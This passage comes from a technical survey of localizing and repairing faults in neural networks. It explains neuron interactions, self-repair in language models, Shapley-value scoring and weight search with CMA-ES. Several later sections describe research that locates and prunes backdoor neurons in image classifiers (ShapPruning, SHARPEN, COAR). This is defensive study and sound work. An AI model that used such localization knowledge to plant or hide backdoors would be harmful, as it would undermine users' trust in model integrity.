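These bounds also do not guarantee that the repaired network is correct, because the optimiser changes the parameters after the bounds are calculated. A guarantee requires a separate proof about the final network. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) describes an earlier approach that provides such a proof by changing only the output layer's weights and then verifying the result. Restricting the repair to one layer removes much of the choice that localization offers about which parameters to change.

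## What single-neuron interventions miss when neurons interact

CARE, SODA and most other causal ranking methods intervene on one neuron at a time. The resulting ranking can mislead even when each measurement is exact, because the effect of changing a neuron depends on the activations of the other neurons. Two small networks show how this happens.

### An OR network and an AND network

Both networks have two neurons, h1 and h2, in the same layer, and both equal 1 on a failing input. Each network fails when y = 1 and passes when y = 0.

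OR network: y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

AND network: y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

In the OR network, either neuron alone produces the failure. In the AND network, the failure needs both. Setting neurons to 0 on the failing input lowers y by these amounts:

| Intervention | Effect in the OR network | Effect in the AND network |
|---|---|---|
| do(h1 = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| do(h2 = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| do(h1 = 0, h2 = 0) | 1 | 1 |
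| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

The last row follows from the definition

interaction = joint effect − effect of h1 alone − effect of h2 alone

This is also the amount by which one neuron's effect changes when the other is ablated. Ablating h1 raises the effect of h2 from 0 to 1 in the OR network and lowers it from 1 to 0 in the AND network.

The ReLU units create the interaction. In both networks y depends only on the sum h1 + h2, which falls from 2 to 1 to 0 as the experimenter ablates one neuron and then the other. The OR network's output stays the same after the first ablation and drops after the second, while the AND network's output drops after the first and stays the same after the second. If y were linear in the sum, as in y = (h1 + h2)/2, each ablation would lower y by 0.5 and the interaction would be zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove more generally that the interaction between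 a component and the signals that bypass it is zero if the later layers respond linearly over the relevant range, and that otherwise its maximum size depends on how far the activations move and how sharply the response bends.

Neurons in different layers can interact without any nonlinearity. If h2 = h1 and y = h2, ablating either neuron or both has an effect of 1, as in the AND network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads detect a repeated name and others use that information. All 36 pairs with one head from each group had a negative interaction.

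Testing pairs is not always enough either. If any one of three neurons can produce a failure on its own, ablating one or two of them has an effect of 0, and only ablating all three has an effect of 1. CARE's census network has 139 neurons, which form 9,591 pairs and 437,989 triples.

The result also depends on the starting input. Suppose the experimenter starts with a passing input, on which both neurons are 0, and sets h1 to 1. In the OR network y rises to 1, which reveals the neuron that the single ablation missed. In the AND network y stays at 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, for circuits in general, one direction of patching cannot recover complete OR gates and the other cannot recover complete AND gates. Patching in both directions therefore finds all four neurons in these examples, but takes twice as many interventions.

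### Overdetermined failures

The OR network is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient. In an example Mueller takes from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one rock at a time changes nothing, which implies that neither rock broke the bottle. Mueller expects similar errors in neural networks because a layer contains many neurons, some with similar effects, and because researchers can often prune a network heavily without much loss of performance.

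Single ablations can also miss important neurons whose individual effects are small but not zero. Suppose that two neurons each add 5 to the input x of a unit that computes 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which levels off near 1. The output is 0.99995 with both neurons active, 0.9933 with one, and 0.5 with neither. Ablating either neuron alone lowers the output by less than 0.007, while ablating both lowers it by about 0.5. A ranking by single effects would probably place both neurons among the irrelevant ones.

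A related case is preemption. If Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, Billy's misses, but it would have hit the bottle had Suzy missed. An experimenter who already suspects Suzy's rock can remove it and then discover that Billy's matters. With simultaneous causes, the experimenter may have no candidate cause to start from, so Mueller thinks some search over sets of components may be necessary.

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that simultaneous overdetermination had not yet been demonstrated in large language models. Causes of the same effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable contribution. The closest neuron-level evidence concerns stored facts. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) defines "degenerate knowledge neurons" as sets in which suppressing some of the neurons does not significantly reduce the probability of a fact, but suppressing all of them does. *Cracking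 Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea from pairs to larger groups that can each express the same fact. Individual neurons may still have small effects, because both definitions depend on what counts as a significant reduction. Those effects hardly matter to an engineer who wants to remove a false statement, because the model could still repeat it after one group was suppressed.

### Effects that do not carry along a chain

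Mueller's second argument is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. If one neuron affects a second, and the second affects the output, the first may still not affect the output. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

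A network can have the same structure. Let

h = u, g = u, y = 1 + h − g

and suppose that u = 1 and the network fails whenever y is at least 1. Forcing h to 0 lowers y to 0 and removes the failure. Forcing u to 0 changes h from 1 to 0 as well, but it also changes g, so y stays at 1. Here the effects of u along two paths cancel.

Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives conditions that rule such cases out. Suppose that X2 depends on X1, and X3 depends on X2. Then X3 must also depend on X1 if:

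- X2 lies on every causal path from X1 to X3, and
- for every value that X2 can take, some value of X1 produces it.

The network above breaks the first condition because g provides a second path. Halpern illustrates a failure of the second condition with a man who plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button with his right hand. A dog bites that hand, so he uses his left. The bite changes how he presses the button, and pressing the button sets off the bomb, but the bomb would have gone off without the bite. The outcome would have changed only if nobody had pressed the button, and the bite cannot bring that about. Similarly, a neuron may only be able to move a later neuron's value between 2 and 3, when the output would change only if that value fell below 1.

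These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since effects along several paths don't always cancel. Halpern also proves an exact condition, which is that some other value of X1, together with the resulting value of X2, changes X3. Checking this means testing the effect of X1 on X3 directly.

Causation is still not transitive under the more careful definition of an actual cause from the previous section. *Causes and Explanations* gives the example of a patient who receives medicine on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not give him a second dose, which would be fatal. Monday's treatment causes the lack of treatment on Tuesday, and the lack of treatment causes him to be alive on Wednesday, but Monday's treatment does not cause him to be alive on Wednesday.

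Mueller expects transitivity to fail often in neural networks. If the middle layer has n neurons, there are n paths from a neuron before it to a neuron after it, and one neuron rarely controls another on its own. The exception is a bottleneck that all the information passes through, such as a layer's complete output.

Mueller's own experiment shows that a search based only on the output can miss earlier steps in a model's computation. Earlier researchers had mapped how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. Their map contained a feature for "next in the sequence", but nothing that led to it. Mueller repeated the search using this feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's prediction. The new map showed detectors for particular numbers feeding detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences.

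For repair, this omission is less serious than a hidden redundant cause. Mueller grants that the components that affect the output may be enough for someone who only wants to edit or prune a model. In the network above, changing u alone would not remove the failure, so a ranking correctly scores u at zero. But that score is valid only while both paths remain. Once a repair fixes h at 0, the output becomes y = 1 − u, and u determines whether the network fails.

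### Compensation in language models

In the OR network, h2 behaves the same whether or not h1 is present, but later components in a language model may change their behavior when an earlier one is removed. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to compute a score for every possible next word. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to a particular word's score. Its total effect is how far that score falls when an experimenter ablates the layer and lets the outputs of later layers change in response.

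McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared a layer's direct effect with the effect of ablating it in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. For most layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect, although it would be expected to do at least as much because it can also disrupt later layers.

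When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from MLP layers, which contain the model's neurons and normally lower the leading word's score, but lowered it less after the ablation. The model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and that earlier researchers had suggested as the cause.

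Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Their main experiment ran a billion-parameter model on a million tokens (words or parts of words). They defined compensation as the gap between the expected and actual change in the model's score. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, the compensation is 0.3. They found some compensation for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

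Part of the compensation was a side effect of how the model rescales its running total. Before computing the scores, the model divides this total by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the divisor shrinks and the remaining contributions have more effect on the scores. If the divisor falls by 2%, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3, which offsets more than half of a loss of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

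A few neurons often accounted for much of the remaining compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in its last layer, the strongest compensating neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the prompt. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so an experimenter could not identify all the compensating neurons from a few examples.

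### Backups that switch on and opposition that eases

More recent work gives conflicting explanations of compensation. In one, a dormant backup starts working when the primary component fails. In the other, a later component counteracts the primary component's output all along, and this effect disappears when that output is gone.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) supports the first account with evidence from GPT-2 small. On the task Li and Janson used, where the model must choose between "Mary" and "John", three attention heads help copy the correct name to the output. The correct name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 points. Ablating all three heads reduced this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the interaction is positive,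 as in the OR network.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network. Both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated. Their method therefore measures each candidate twice:

score = size of its effect with the primary heads removed − size of its effect with them present

In the OR network, with h1 as the primary neuron, h2 scores 1 − 0 = 1. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score measured only in the intact model. When the researchers instead removed three different heads whose loss did similar damage, the method's figure fell to about 40%, so it was finding backups specific to the original primary heads. The method needs only two ablations per candidate,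 but the experimenter must already know which primary components to remove.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the second account using individual neurons and other small components in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, the researchers found a core of one or two neurons that favoured the correct verdict. They then moved the core's activation in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component to the correct verdict followed a nearly straight line:

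contribution = own + γ·λ

Suppose a component has own = 1 and γ = −2. Normally it contributes −1, which counts against the correct verdict. At λ = 0, where the core carries no information about the answer, the component contributes +1. An experimenter who compares only these two states would see the component switch from opposing the correct verdict to acting as a backup for the core, even though it follows the same rule throughout.

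Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, meaning they counteracted the core. Lines fitted to three values of λ explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in contributions at intermediate values, which is good evidence against a sudden switch within the range tested. But the researchers studied only one task, and they selected components whose weights linked them to words about truth or falsity.

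Both mechanisms may operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took a 410-million-parameter model and removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. The response from backup heads grew, while suppression by other heads fell almost to zero by the tenth removal. Once that suppression is gone, reducing it can no longer compensate for the loss of more heads.

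Components often oppose each other even without an ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. GPT-2, one of the two exceptions, has well-documented backup heads, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot be the only source of compensation.

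The amount restored varies widely between behaviours. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the same text earlier. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, ablating the five heads that seemed most responsible removed only 4.7% and 3.6% of the benefit from repetition. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a community of 443 connected heads removed 97.1%.

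The effect of an intervention also depends on its layer. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), researchers combined the weights of separately trained models and erased part of the internal signal at layer 8. By the end of the network, 98.7% to 99.8% of the erased part had returned, above the predicted 30% to 95%. Interventions at layers 3 to 8 had almost no lasting effect on the output, but those at layers 20 and 25 had a lasting effect.

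### What interaction does to a repair

When a neuron is ablated, later neurons can compensate and hide what it normally does. This causes errors when someone is trying to understand the network, but it is partly useful information for repair. If ablating a neuron barely reduces the failure because later neurons compensate, permanently removing it will barely reduce the failure either. The ablation score is misleading when an engineer uses it to predict the effect of changing several neurons, or of changing a neuron's weights in some other way.

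The OR network shows how a repair can leave a cause in place. Suppose that localization selects only h1, and that the search can change its outgoing weight w:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − w·h1 − h2)

Reducing w from 1 to 0 does not help, because h2 still produces the failure. At w = −1, the failing input gives y = 1 − ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 0, so the network passes. This repair makes h1 cancel h2, so on a new input with h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, nothing cancels h2 and the network fails. If both neurons are active on every failing input in the test set, the repair will appear to work perfectly.

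In an AND network, single-neuron interventions can make a useful neuron look faulty. Suppose h1 recognises stop signs, h2 recognises a yellow sticker, and the network wrongly reports a speed limit only when both are active. Each neuron has an effect of 1 on the failing images, so the two tie in the ranking. Ablating h1, however, would remove the failure by destroying the network's ability to recognise stop signs. Distinguishing the two neurons requires a measurement on clean images.

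Vaidyanathan and colleagues found shared responsibility of this kind in GPT-2 small. One head pushed the model towards the wrong name, and ablating it increased the correct name's lead by 1.25 points. After they had ablated a second head, from a group that normally helps the model choose the right name, ablating the first increased the lead by only 0.62 points. Half of the harm attributed to the first head therefore depended on the second.

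A ranking can also go out of date after the first change. In the OR network, ablating h1 turns h2 from an apparently irrelevant neuron into the sole cause of the failure, while in the AND network it makes h2 irrelevant. The direction of an effect can also reverse. One of the backup heads in GPT-2 small lowered the correct name's lead by 0.36 points in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 once the primary heads were removed. Similarly, ablating the 118 heads outside the main circuit reduced the lead by 1.44 points when the circuit was intact but increased it by 1.08 once the circuit's 26 heads had been ablated, so ablating all 144 heads in the model did less damage than ablating only those 26.

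Changing weights can alter compensation too. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one of GPT-2's name-copying heads increased as researchers fine-tuned the model on the task. They suggest that fine-tuning adds backup heads, but they did not test this and examined only this head in detail.

An engineer can respond by changing one neuron, measuring the others again and repeating. This works in the AND network, where the first change removes the failure. It also works for preemption if the first change removes the primary component. In the OR network, every neuron initially scores zero, so the scores can't show which neuron to change first. Patching from a failing input into a passing one can identify a neuron to start with. An engineer can also score neurons in groups, for instance with Shapley values, which divide the joint effect equally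 between h1 and h2 in both the AND and OR networks.

### When a few neurons dominate

Rushing and Nanda argue that single ablations remain useful because importance is very unevenly distributed. If a few components have effects of 10 and most have effects near 0.1, compensation of 70% reduces the large effects to 3, still far above the rest. They add that compensation can sometimes be complete, and that components near the cut-off for importance may be misclassified. McGrath and colleagues also point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablations still give some information about importance. Both arguments are about finding important components, but a repair also has to remove nearly all of the failure.

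The true-or-false experiments by Ahmad and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this reply. A single neuron accounted for 52.7% of the total effect in Llama-3-8B, and pairs of neurons accounted for between 53.9% and 56.6% in the other three models. An engineer looking for neurons that influence these verdicts could sensibly start with these core neurons. Yet even when the researchers gave them the activations they would have had for the opposite answer, the models still favoured the correct verdict on average. If that verdict had been the failure to repair, this change would usually not have fixed it.

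In the name-copying task, by contrast, removing the three primary heads reduced the lead by only 11%, and the results for induction heads were lower still. Dominance depends on the behaviour, so an engineer needs to test for it in each case. The most direct test is to ablate all the selected neurons together on held-out failing inputs. If much of the failure remains, the ranking has missed a cause or other components are compensating.

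Another check is to compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects, but a match does not prove that the neurons act independently. Suppose a network's failure score is the sum of the outputs of one OR network and one AND network. The four single effects are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 2. The joint effect is also 2, because the interactions of +1 and −1 cancel. It is safer to ablate the selected neurons and then score the remaining ones again, as Gong and colleagues do. A neuron whose effect grows substantially belongs in the repair, or at least in the next round of tests.

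Re-scoring can still miss redundant causes if none of them was selected. Random groups offer a way to look for these without trying every pair. If each group contains a random tenth of the neurons, it includes a given pair about 1% of the time, so 300 groups have about a 95% chance of including the pair at least once:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

For the census network, this replaces 9,591 pair tests with 300 group tests, but ablating a tenth of a network may cause damage that hides the pair's effect. Patching the group with activations from a matched passing input should do less damage, because neurons with the same activation on both inputs will not change.

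The inputs and networks used for such tests should resemble those the repair must handle. Interaction tends to be small when paired inputs are nearly identical, such as the singular and plural sentences mentioned earlier. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small programs that researchers had compiled into transformer networks to test interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair. A method that scores neurons one at a time could therefore do well on these networks and still fail on a trained one.

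## Scoring neurons in groups: Shapley values and joint interventions

A neuron's effect depends on which other neurons are active, so an experimenter can measure it many times, ablating a different set of other neurons each time, and average the results. The Shapley value is a systematic average of this kind. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In a neural network, the players are neurons and the winnings are any measured outcome, such as accuracy or the size of a failure.

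Write V(S) for the outcome when the neurons in a set S work normally and the experimenter ablates all the others. Starting with every neuron ablated, the experimenter restores them one at a time. If S contains the neurons restored before neuron i, restoring i changes the outcome by

V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)

The Shapley value of neuron i is the average of this change over all possible orders. The OR and AND networks of the previous section have only two orders each, and the outcome is the failure score y:

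| Order of restoring | OR: h1 adds | OR: h2 adds | AND: h1 adds | AND: h2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, then h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h2, then h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For the OR network, Shapley values are better than single ablation, which gave both neurons a score of 0. But the Shapley values are the same in both networks, even though a repair has to change both neurons in the OR network and only one in the AND network.

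### The interaction index

A second number for each pair of neurons separates the two cases. The Shapley interaction index starts from the difference

δ(S) = V(S ∪ {i, j}) − V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S ∪ {j}) + V(S)

and averages it over the sets S that contain neither i nor j. According to *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), each set has the weight |S|!·(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!, where n is the number of neurons. With two neurons, S can only be empty and its weight is 1, so the index is

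OR network: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

AND network: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1

A negative index means the neurons are redundant, and a positive index means they work together. These signs are the reverse of those in the previous section because this index describes restoring neurons rather than ablating them from an intact network. If two high-ranking neurons have a negative index, an engineer should plan to change both. If the index is positive, changing one may be enough, and the engineer can choose the one that matters less to the network's correct behaviour.

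Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that these indices do not add up to the total effect, and that they can exaggerate interactions or have a misleading sign. Their alternative scores each neuron by its effect when restored first, and assigns the rest of the total effect to pairs. The scores then add up to the correct total for both the OR network (1 + 1 − 1 = 1) and the AND network (0 + 0 + 1 = 1). However, each neuron's own score is measured with every other neuron ablated. A large network does not work at all in that state, so the individual scores would be a poor guide to a repair that changes a few neurons.

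### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to large image classifiers. They scored filters, the units of a convolutional network that each detect one pattern at every position in an image, and ablated each one by fixing its output at its mean.

They chose the Shapley value because it is the only way to divide the outcome among the neurons that meets a few reasonable conditions. A neuron that never changes the outcome gets zero, so the harmless neuron h2 from the opening section would score zero however strongly its activity is associated with failure. Two interchangeable neurons get the same value. Values for different outcomes can be added, so an engineer can calculate one set for the failure and another for accuracy, then combine them.

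A neuron with a Shapley value of zero may still matter, so the reverse of the zero condition does not hold. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that improve performance when both are present or both absent, and harm it when only one is present. Suppose a failure likewise occurs when both neurons are present or both absent, but not when only one is present. Starting with both ablated, restoring one neuron removes the failure (−1) and restoring the other brings it back (+1). Averaged over the two orders, each neuron's Shapley value is 0. Yet ablating either one alone would repair the network, so single ablation finds both neurons, as does the interaction index, which is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

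Calculating the values exactly requires a measurement for every set of neurons, and n neurons form 2ⁿ sets. The 139 neurons of CARE's census network would need about 7 × 10⁴¹ measurements. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the values from randomly drawn orders. Starting with the intact network, they remove filters in the order drawn and record how far the outcome drops at each step, which gives one sample for every filter. Two shortcuts reduce the work:

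- **Early stopping.** Once the network's performance falls below a threshold, they count the effects of all remaining filters as zero. The classifier Inception-v3 stops working after losing about 10% of its filters, so this saves about nine tenths of the measurements.
- **Adaptive sampling.** They want to know which filters are in the top k, not every filter's exact value. They keep a confidence interval for each filter and continue sampling only those whose interval contains the k-th largest value. On a smaller network, SqueezeNet, this needed 8.7% as many samples as ordinary sampling.

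*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies the idea to networks that learn one task after another and still uses the same sampling scheme.

Even with the shortcuts, the method takes a lot of computation. Scoring the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou report a total of about 45 million forward passes, or runs of the network. But they also report 3,000 orders with fewer than 1,500 removals each, which would require at most 4.5 million passes, each on a batch of 128 images.

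If Inception-v3 fails after losing a tenth of its filters, almost all the effects averaged in a Shapley value come from networks that are at least 90% intact. Suppose the network contains an OR pair and an AND pair, and that no filter has any effect once the network has failed. Removing an OR filter matters only if its partner is already gone and the network still works, which happens in about 0.5% of removal orders. Removing an AND filter matters only if its partner is still there and the network still works, which happens in about 9.5% of orders. The Shapley values are then about 0.005 and 0.095 instead of 1/2 for both, so redundant neurons rank far too low, much as they do under single ablation.

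One of Ghorbani and Zou's experiments fits this calculation. They trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which encourages redundancy, and its Shapley values were more concentrated around zero.

The main results show that a network's accuracy can depend heavily on a few filters. Removing the top 10 filters from Inception-v3 reduced its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

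Ghorbani and Zou also attempted two repairs. SqueezeNet, trained to recognise gender from photographs of celebrities, correctly classified only 54.7% of black women in a test set balanced by race and gender. Removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values for accuracy on this set raised that to 81.9% and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. They scored the filters on half the images and measured accuracy on the other half, so the improvement is not just a fit to the scoring images. Neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, reached an average of 88.7% after removing 105 filters, many more than Neuron Shapley removed.

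The other repair targeted adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to cause an error. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the change could still design a new attack that worked.

### Shapley values for backdoors

*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to backdoors. This version, ShapPruning, uses the attack success rate as the outcome. It needs only the backdoored network and about one clean image per class, to which the defender adds a reconstructed trigger.

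ShapPruning stops evaluating an order early once the attack success rate drops below a threshold such as 0.2. It discards the remaining filters' samples instead of recording zeros, because zeros would penalise an important neuron that happened to come late. After the first 30 orders, it also tends to remove the highest-scoring neurons early, so that they get more samples. Guan and colleagues tested this against a reference ranking from 5,000 orders. With 50 orders, 46 of ShapPruning's top 50 neurons were in the reference top 70, compared with 27 for Neuron Shapley's adaptive sampling.

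On traffic signs, pruning about 1% of neurons and briefly retraining on the clean images reduced the attack success rate from 99.6% to 0.49%. Accuracy fell from 97.03% to 96.94%. Reconstructing the trigger took 671 seconds, and estimating the Shapley values and repairing the network took another 586 seconds. When Guan and colleagues had no clean images and reconstructed some from the network, they also calculated Shapley values for accuracy and selected neurons that mattered to the backdoor but not to accuracy.

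### How SHARPEN approximates Shapley values

SHARPEN, the 2026 method of Xinyu Sun and colleagues, replaces sampling with Deep SHAP, an approximation that takes a single backward pass. Deep SHAP builds on a method called DeepLIFT. For a unit with one input, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) replaces the gradient with the slope between a reference state and the actual state:

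slope = (change in output) / (change in input)

This solves the saturation problem from the section on interventions. The rule gives the correct effect of 1 for the saturated unit in that section, as integrated gradients did.

The rule also gives the right answer for the OR and AND networks. In both, the sum h1 + h2 goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2 and each neuron gets 1/2.

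In general, though, the values are only approximate. In the AND network's formula, y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), let h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. The sum rises from 0 to 3 and the output from 0 to 2, so the slope is 2/3 and the neurons get 4/3 and 2/3. Their true Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2. The error arises because a straight line replaces a bent response, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes as linearizing the network's nonlinear components. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) uses this approximation for speed. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the approximation makes DeepLIFT's estimates biased, unlike those from randomly drawn orders, which become more accurate as more orders are drawn.

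### SHARPEN's localization

SHARPEN uses these values to compare two networks. For a backdoor, it works as follows:

1. Give the same triggered image to the backdoored model and to a clean version of it. With clean images as the reference, calculate the contribution of every unit in a chosen set of layers.
2. Score each layer by the average absolute difference between its units' contributions in the two models.
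3. In the highest-scoring layers, score each neuron by |contribution in the backdoored model − contribution in the clean model|, and select the top K.
4. For a convolutional filter, find the weights that contribute most to the suspicious activation, by multiplying each weight by its input.

In one test on the image classifier VGG16, the researchers selected the last two dense layers, which had the highest scores, and two late convolutional layers.

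The procedure needs a clean model whose neurons correspond one to one with those of the backdoored model. The researchers had one because they trained a normal network for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and then added the backdoor in 10 more. Someone who downloads a suspicious network has no such model, and if they did, they could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one. ShapPruning is therefore more practical for most defenders, though it is slower at finding the neurons.

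The comparison is also weaker causal evidence than an ablation. A neuron's contribution may change because of the backdoor or because of ordinary drift during the extra training. Because the comparison uses the absolute value of the change, a neuron whose contribution shrank can rank as high as one whose contribution grew. In the paper's example, channel 42 of a convolutional layer responds strongly to the main object in the clean model and much more weakly in the backdoored one. This shows that the attack changed the channel, but the channel may have lost a normal function without carrying the trigger's signal.

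SHARPEN treats the units of one layer at a time as the players. Ghorbani and Zou criticised this approach in 2020 because it leaves out interactions between neurons in different layers. SHARPEN also does not calculate interaction indices, so its ranking cannot distinguish an OR pair from an AND pair, and any coordination between neurons has to come from the search for new weights.

### CMA-ES: learning which weights to change together

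For this search, SHARPEN uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes a loop that draws a set of candidates in each round from

m + σ · N(0, C)

Here m is the current best guess for the weights, σ sets the typical step size, and N(0, C) is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. The covariance matrix C determines which weights tend to change together. After ranking the candidates, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best ones and updates σ and C. In its simplest form, the update of C is

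C ← (1 − c)·C + c·y·yᵀ

where y is the step that led to the best candidate, divided by σ, and c is a learning rate. Suppose there are two weights, which start out independent, and c = 0.2. If the best step lowers both weights by one unit, so that y = (−1, −1), their covariance rises from 0 to 0.2. Another such step raises it to 0.36. Later candidates increasingly change the two weights in the same direction.

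This helps with failures like the one in the OR network. With adjustable weights w1 and w2, both starting at 1, the failure score falls only when w1 + w2 drops below 1. Most successful candidates will lower both weights. CMA-ES can learn this pattern, whereas CARE's particle swarm doesn't explicitly track how weights vary together. But until some candidate brings the sum below 1, all candidates have the same failure score, so the score can't guide the search.

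Learning the pattern also slows as the number of weights grows. Hansen estimates that the covariance matrix adapts over roughly n²/μ rounds, where n is now the number of weights and μ is the effective number of candidates contributing to each update. For 100 weights and μ = 5, that is about 2,000 rounds. A single filter in VGG16's last convolutional block has 4,608 weights, and their covariance matrix has 10.6 million distinct entries, so SHARPEN narrows the search to individual weights within a filter.

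The search minimises a weighted sum of four quantities: the remaining failure, the loss of accuracy, the size of the weight changes, and the distance between the repaired network's activations on failing inputs and the original network's activations on benign ones. Reducing this distance has a similar aim to patching from a passing input, but here the weights have to produce the normal activations.

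Learning the covariances may not be essential. When Xinyu Sun and colleagues replaced CMA-ES with RACOS, which searches inside a shrinking box, unfairness fell by more on average, but accuracy also fell slightly more.

### Ablating random groups

Ablating groups of neurons measures joint effects without approximating the network. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ablated random groups of filters or other components and recorded how each group changed the prediction for an image. They then used linear regression to score each component, so that the scores in a group add up to approximately the group's effect. Their method, COAR, used between 50,000 and 200,000 groups, each containing 5% or 10% of the network's components.

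In an image classifier with 22,720 filters, COAR's predictions for new groups correlated at 0.65 with the measured effects, compared with 0.34 for summing the effects of single ablations. This is direct evidence that measuring components in groups predicts joint effects better, although a linear model leaves much unexplained.

Small groups cause the same problem here that fragile networks cause for Shapley values. If each group contains 5% of the components, a neuron's partner is intact in 95% of groups. A neuron from an OR pair therefore scores about 0.05, and one from an AND pair about 0.95. Larger groups would bring the scores closer together but might leave the network unable to classify anything.

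Shah and colleagues also used the scores for repair. They took ten images, each with and without a known backdoor trigger, looked for components whose scores differed most between the two versions, and ablated 25 of the network's 2,306 filters. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 37% to 84%, while accuracy on clean images changed by no more than 1%. They acknowledge that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and suggest combining the scores with fine-tuning.

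### Greedy selection and learned masks

Greedy selection ablates the neuron with the largest effect, measures all the others again, and repeats until it has selected k neurons. The first step takes n forward passes, the next n − 1, and so on, for a total of

k·n − k(k − 1)/2

As the previous section explained, this works in the AND network but has no starting point in the OR network.

Working backwards finds which neurons to select in both networks. The experimenter first replaces every neuron's activation with its value on a matched passing input, which removes the failure, and then restores the original activations one at a time. If the failure returns, the experimenter sets that neuron back to its passing value and leaves it there. In the OR network, restoring either neuron brings the failure back, so both remain selected. In the AND network, restoring h1 does not bring the failure back,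 but then restoring h2 does, so only h2 remains selected. One sweep takes only n passes. The result depends on the order, so it makes sense to start by restoring the neurons that matter most to correct behaviour. In a network where restoring one neuron can cancel the effect of another, the final set may also contain neurons that a repair does not need.

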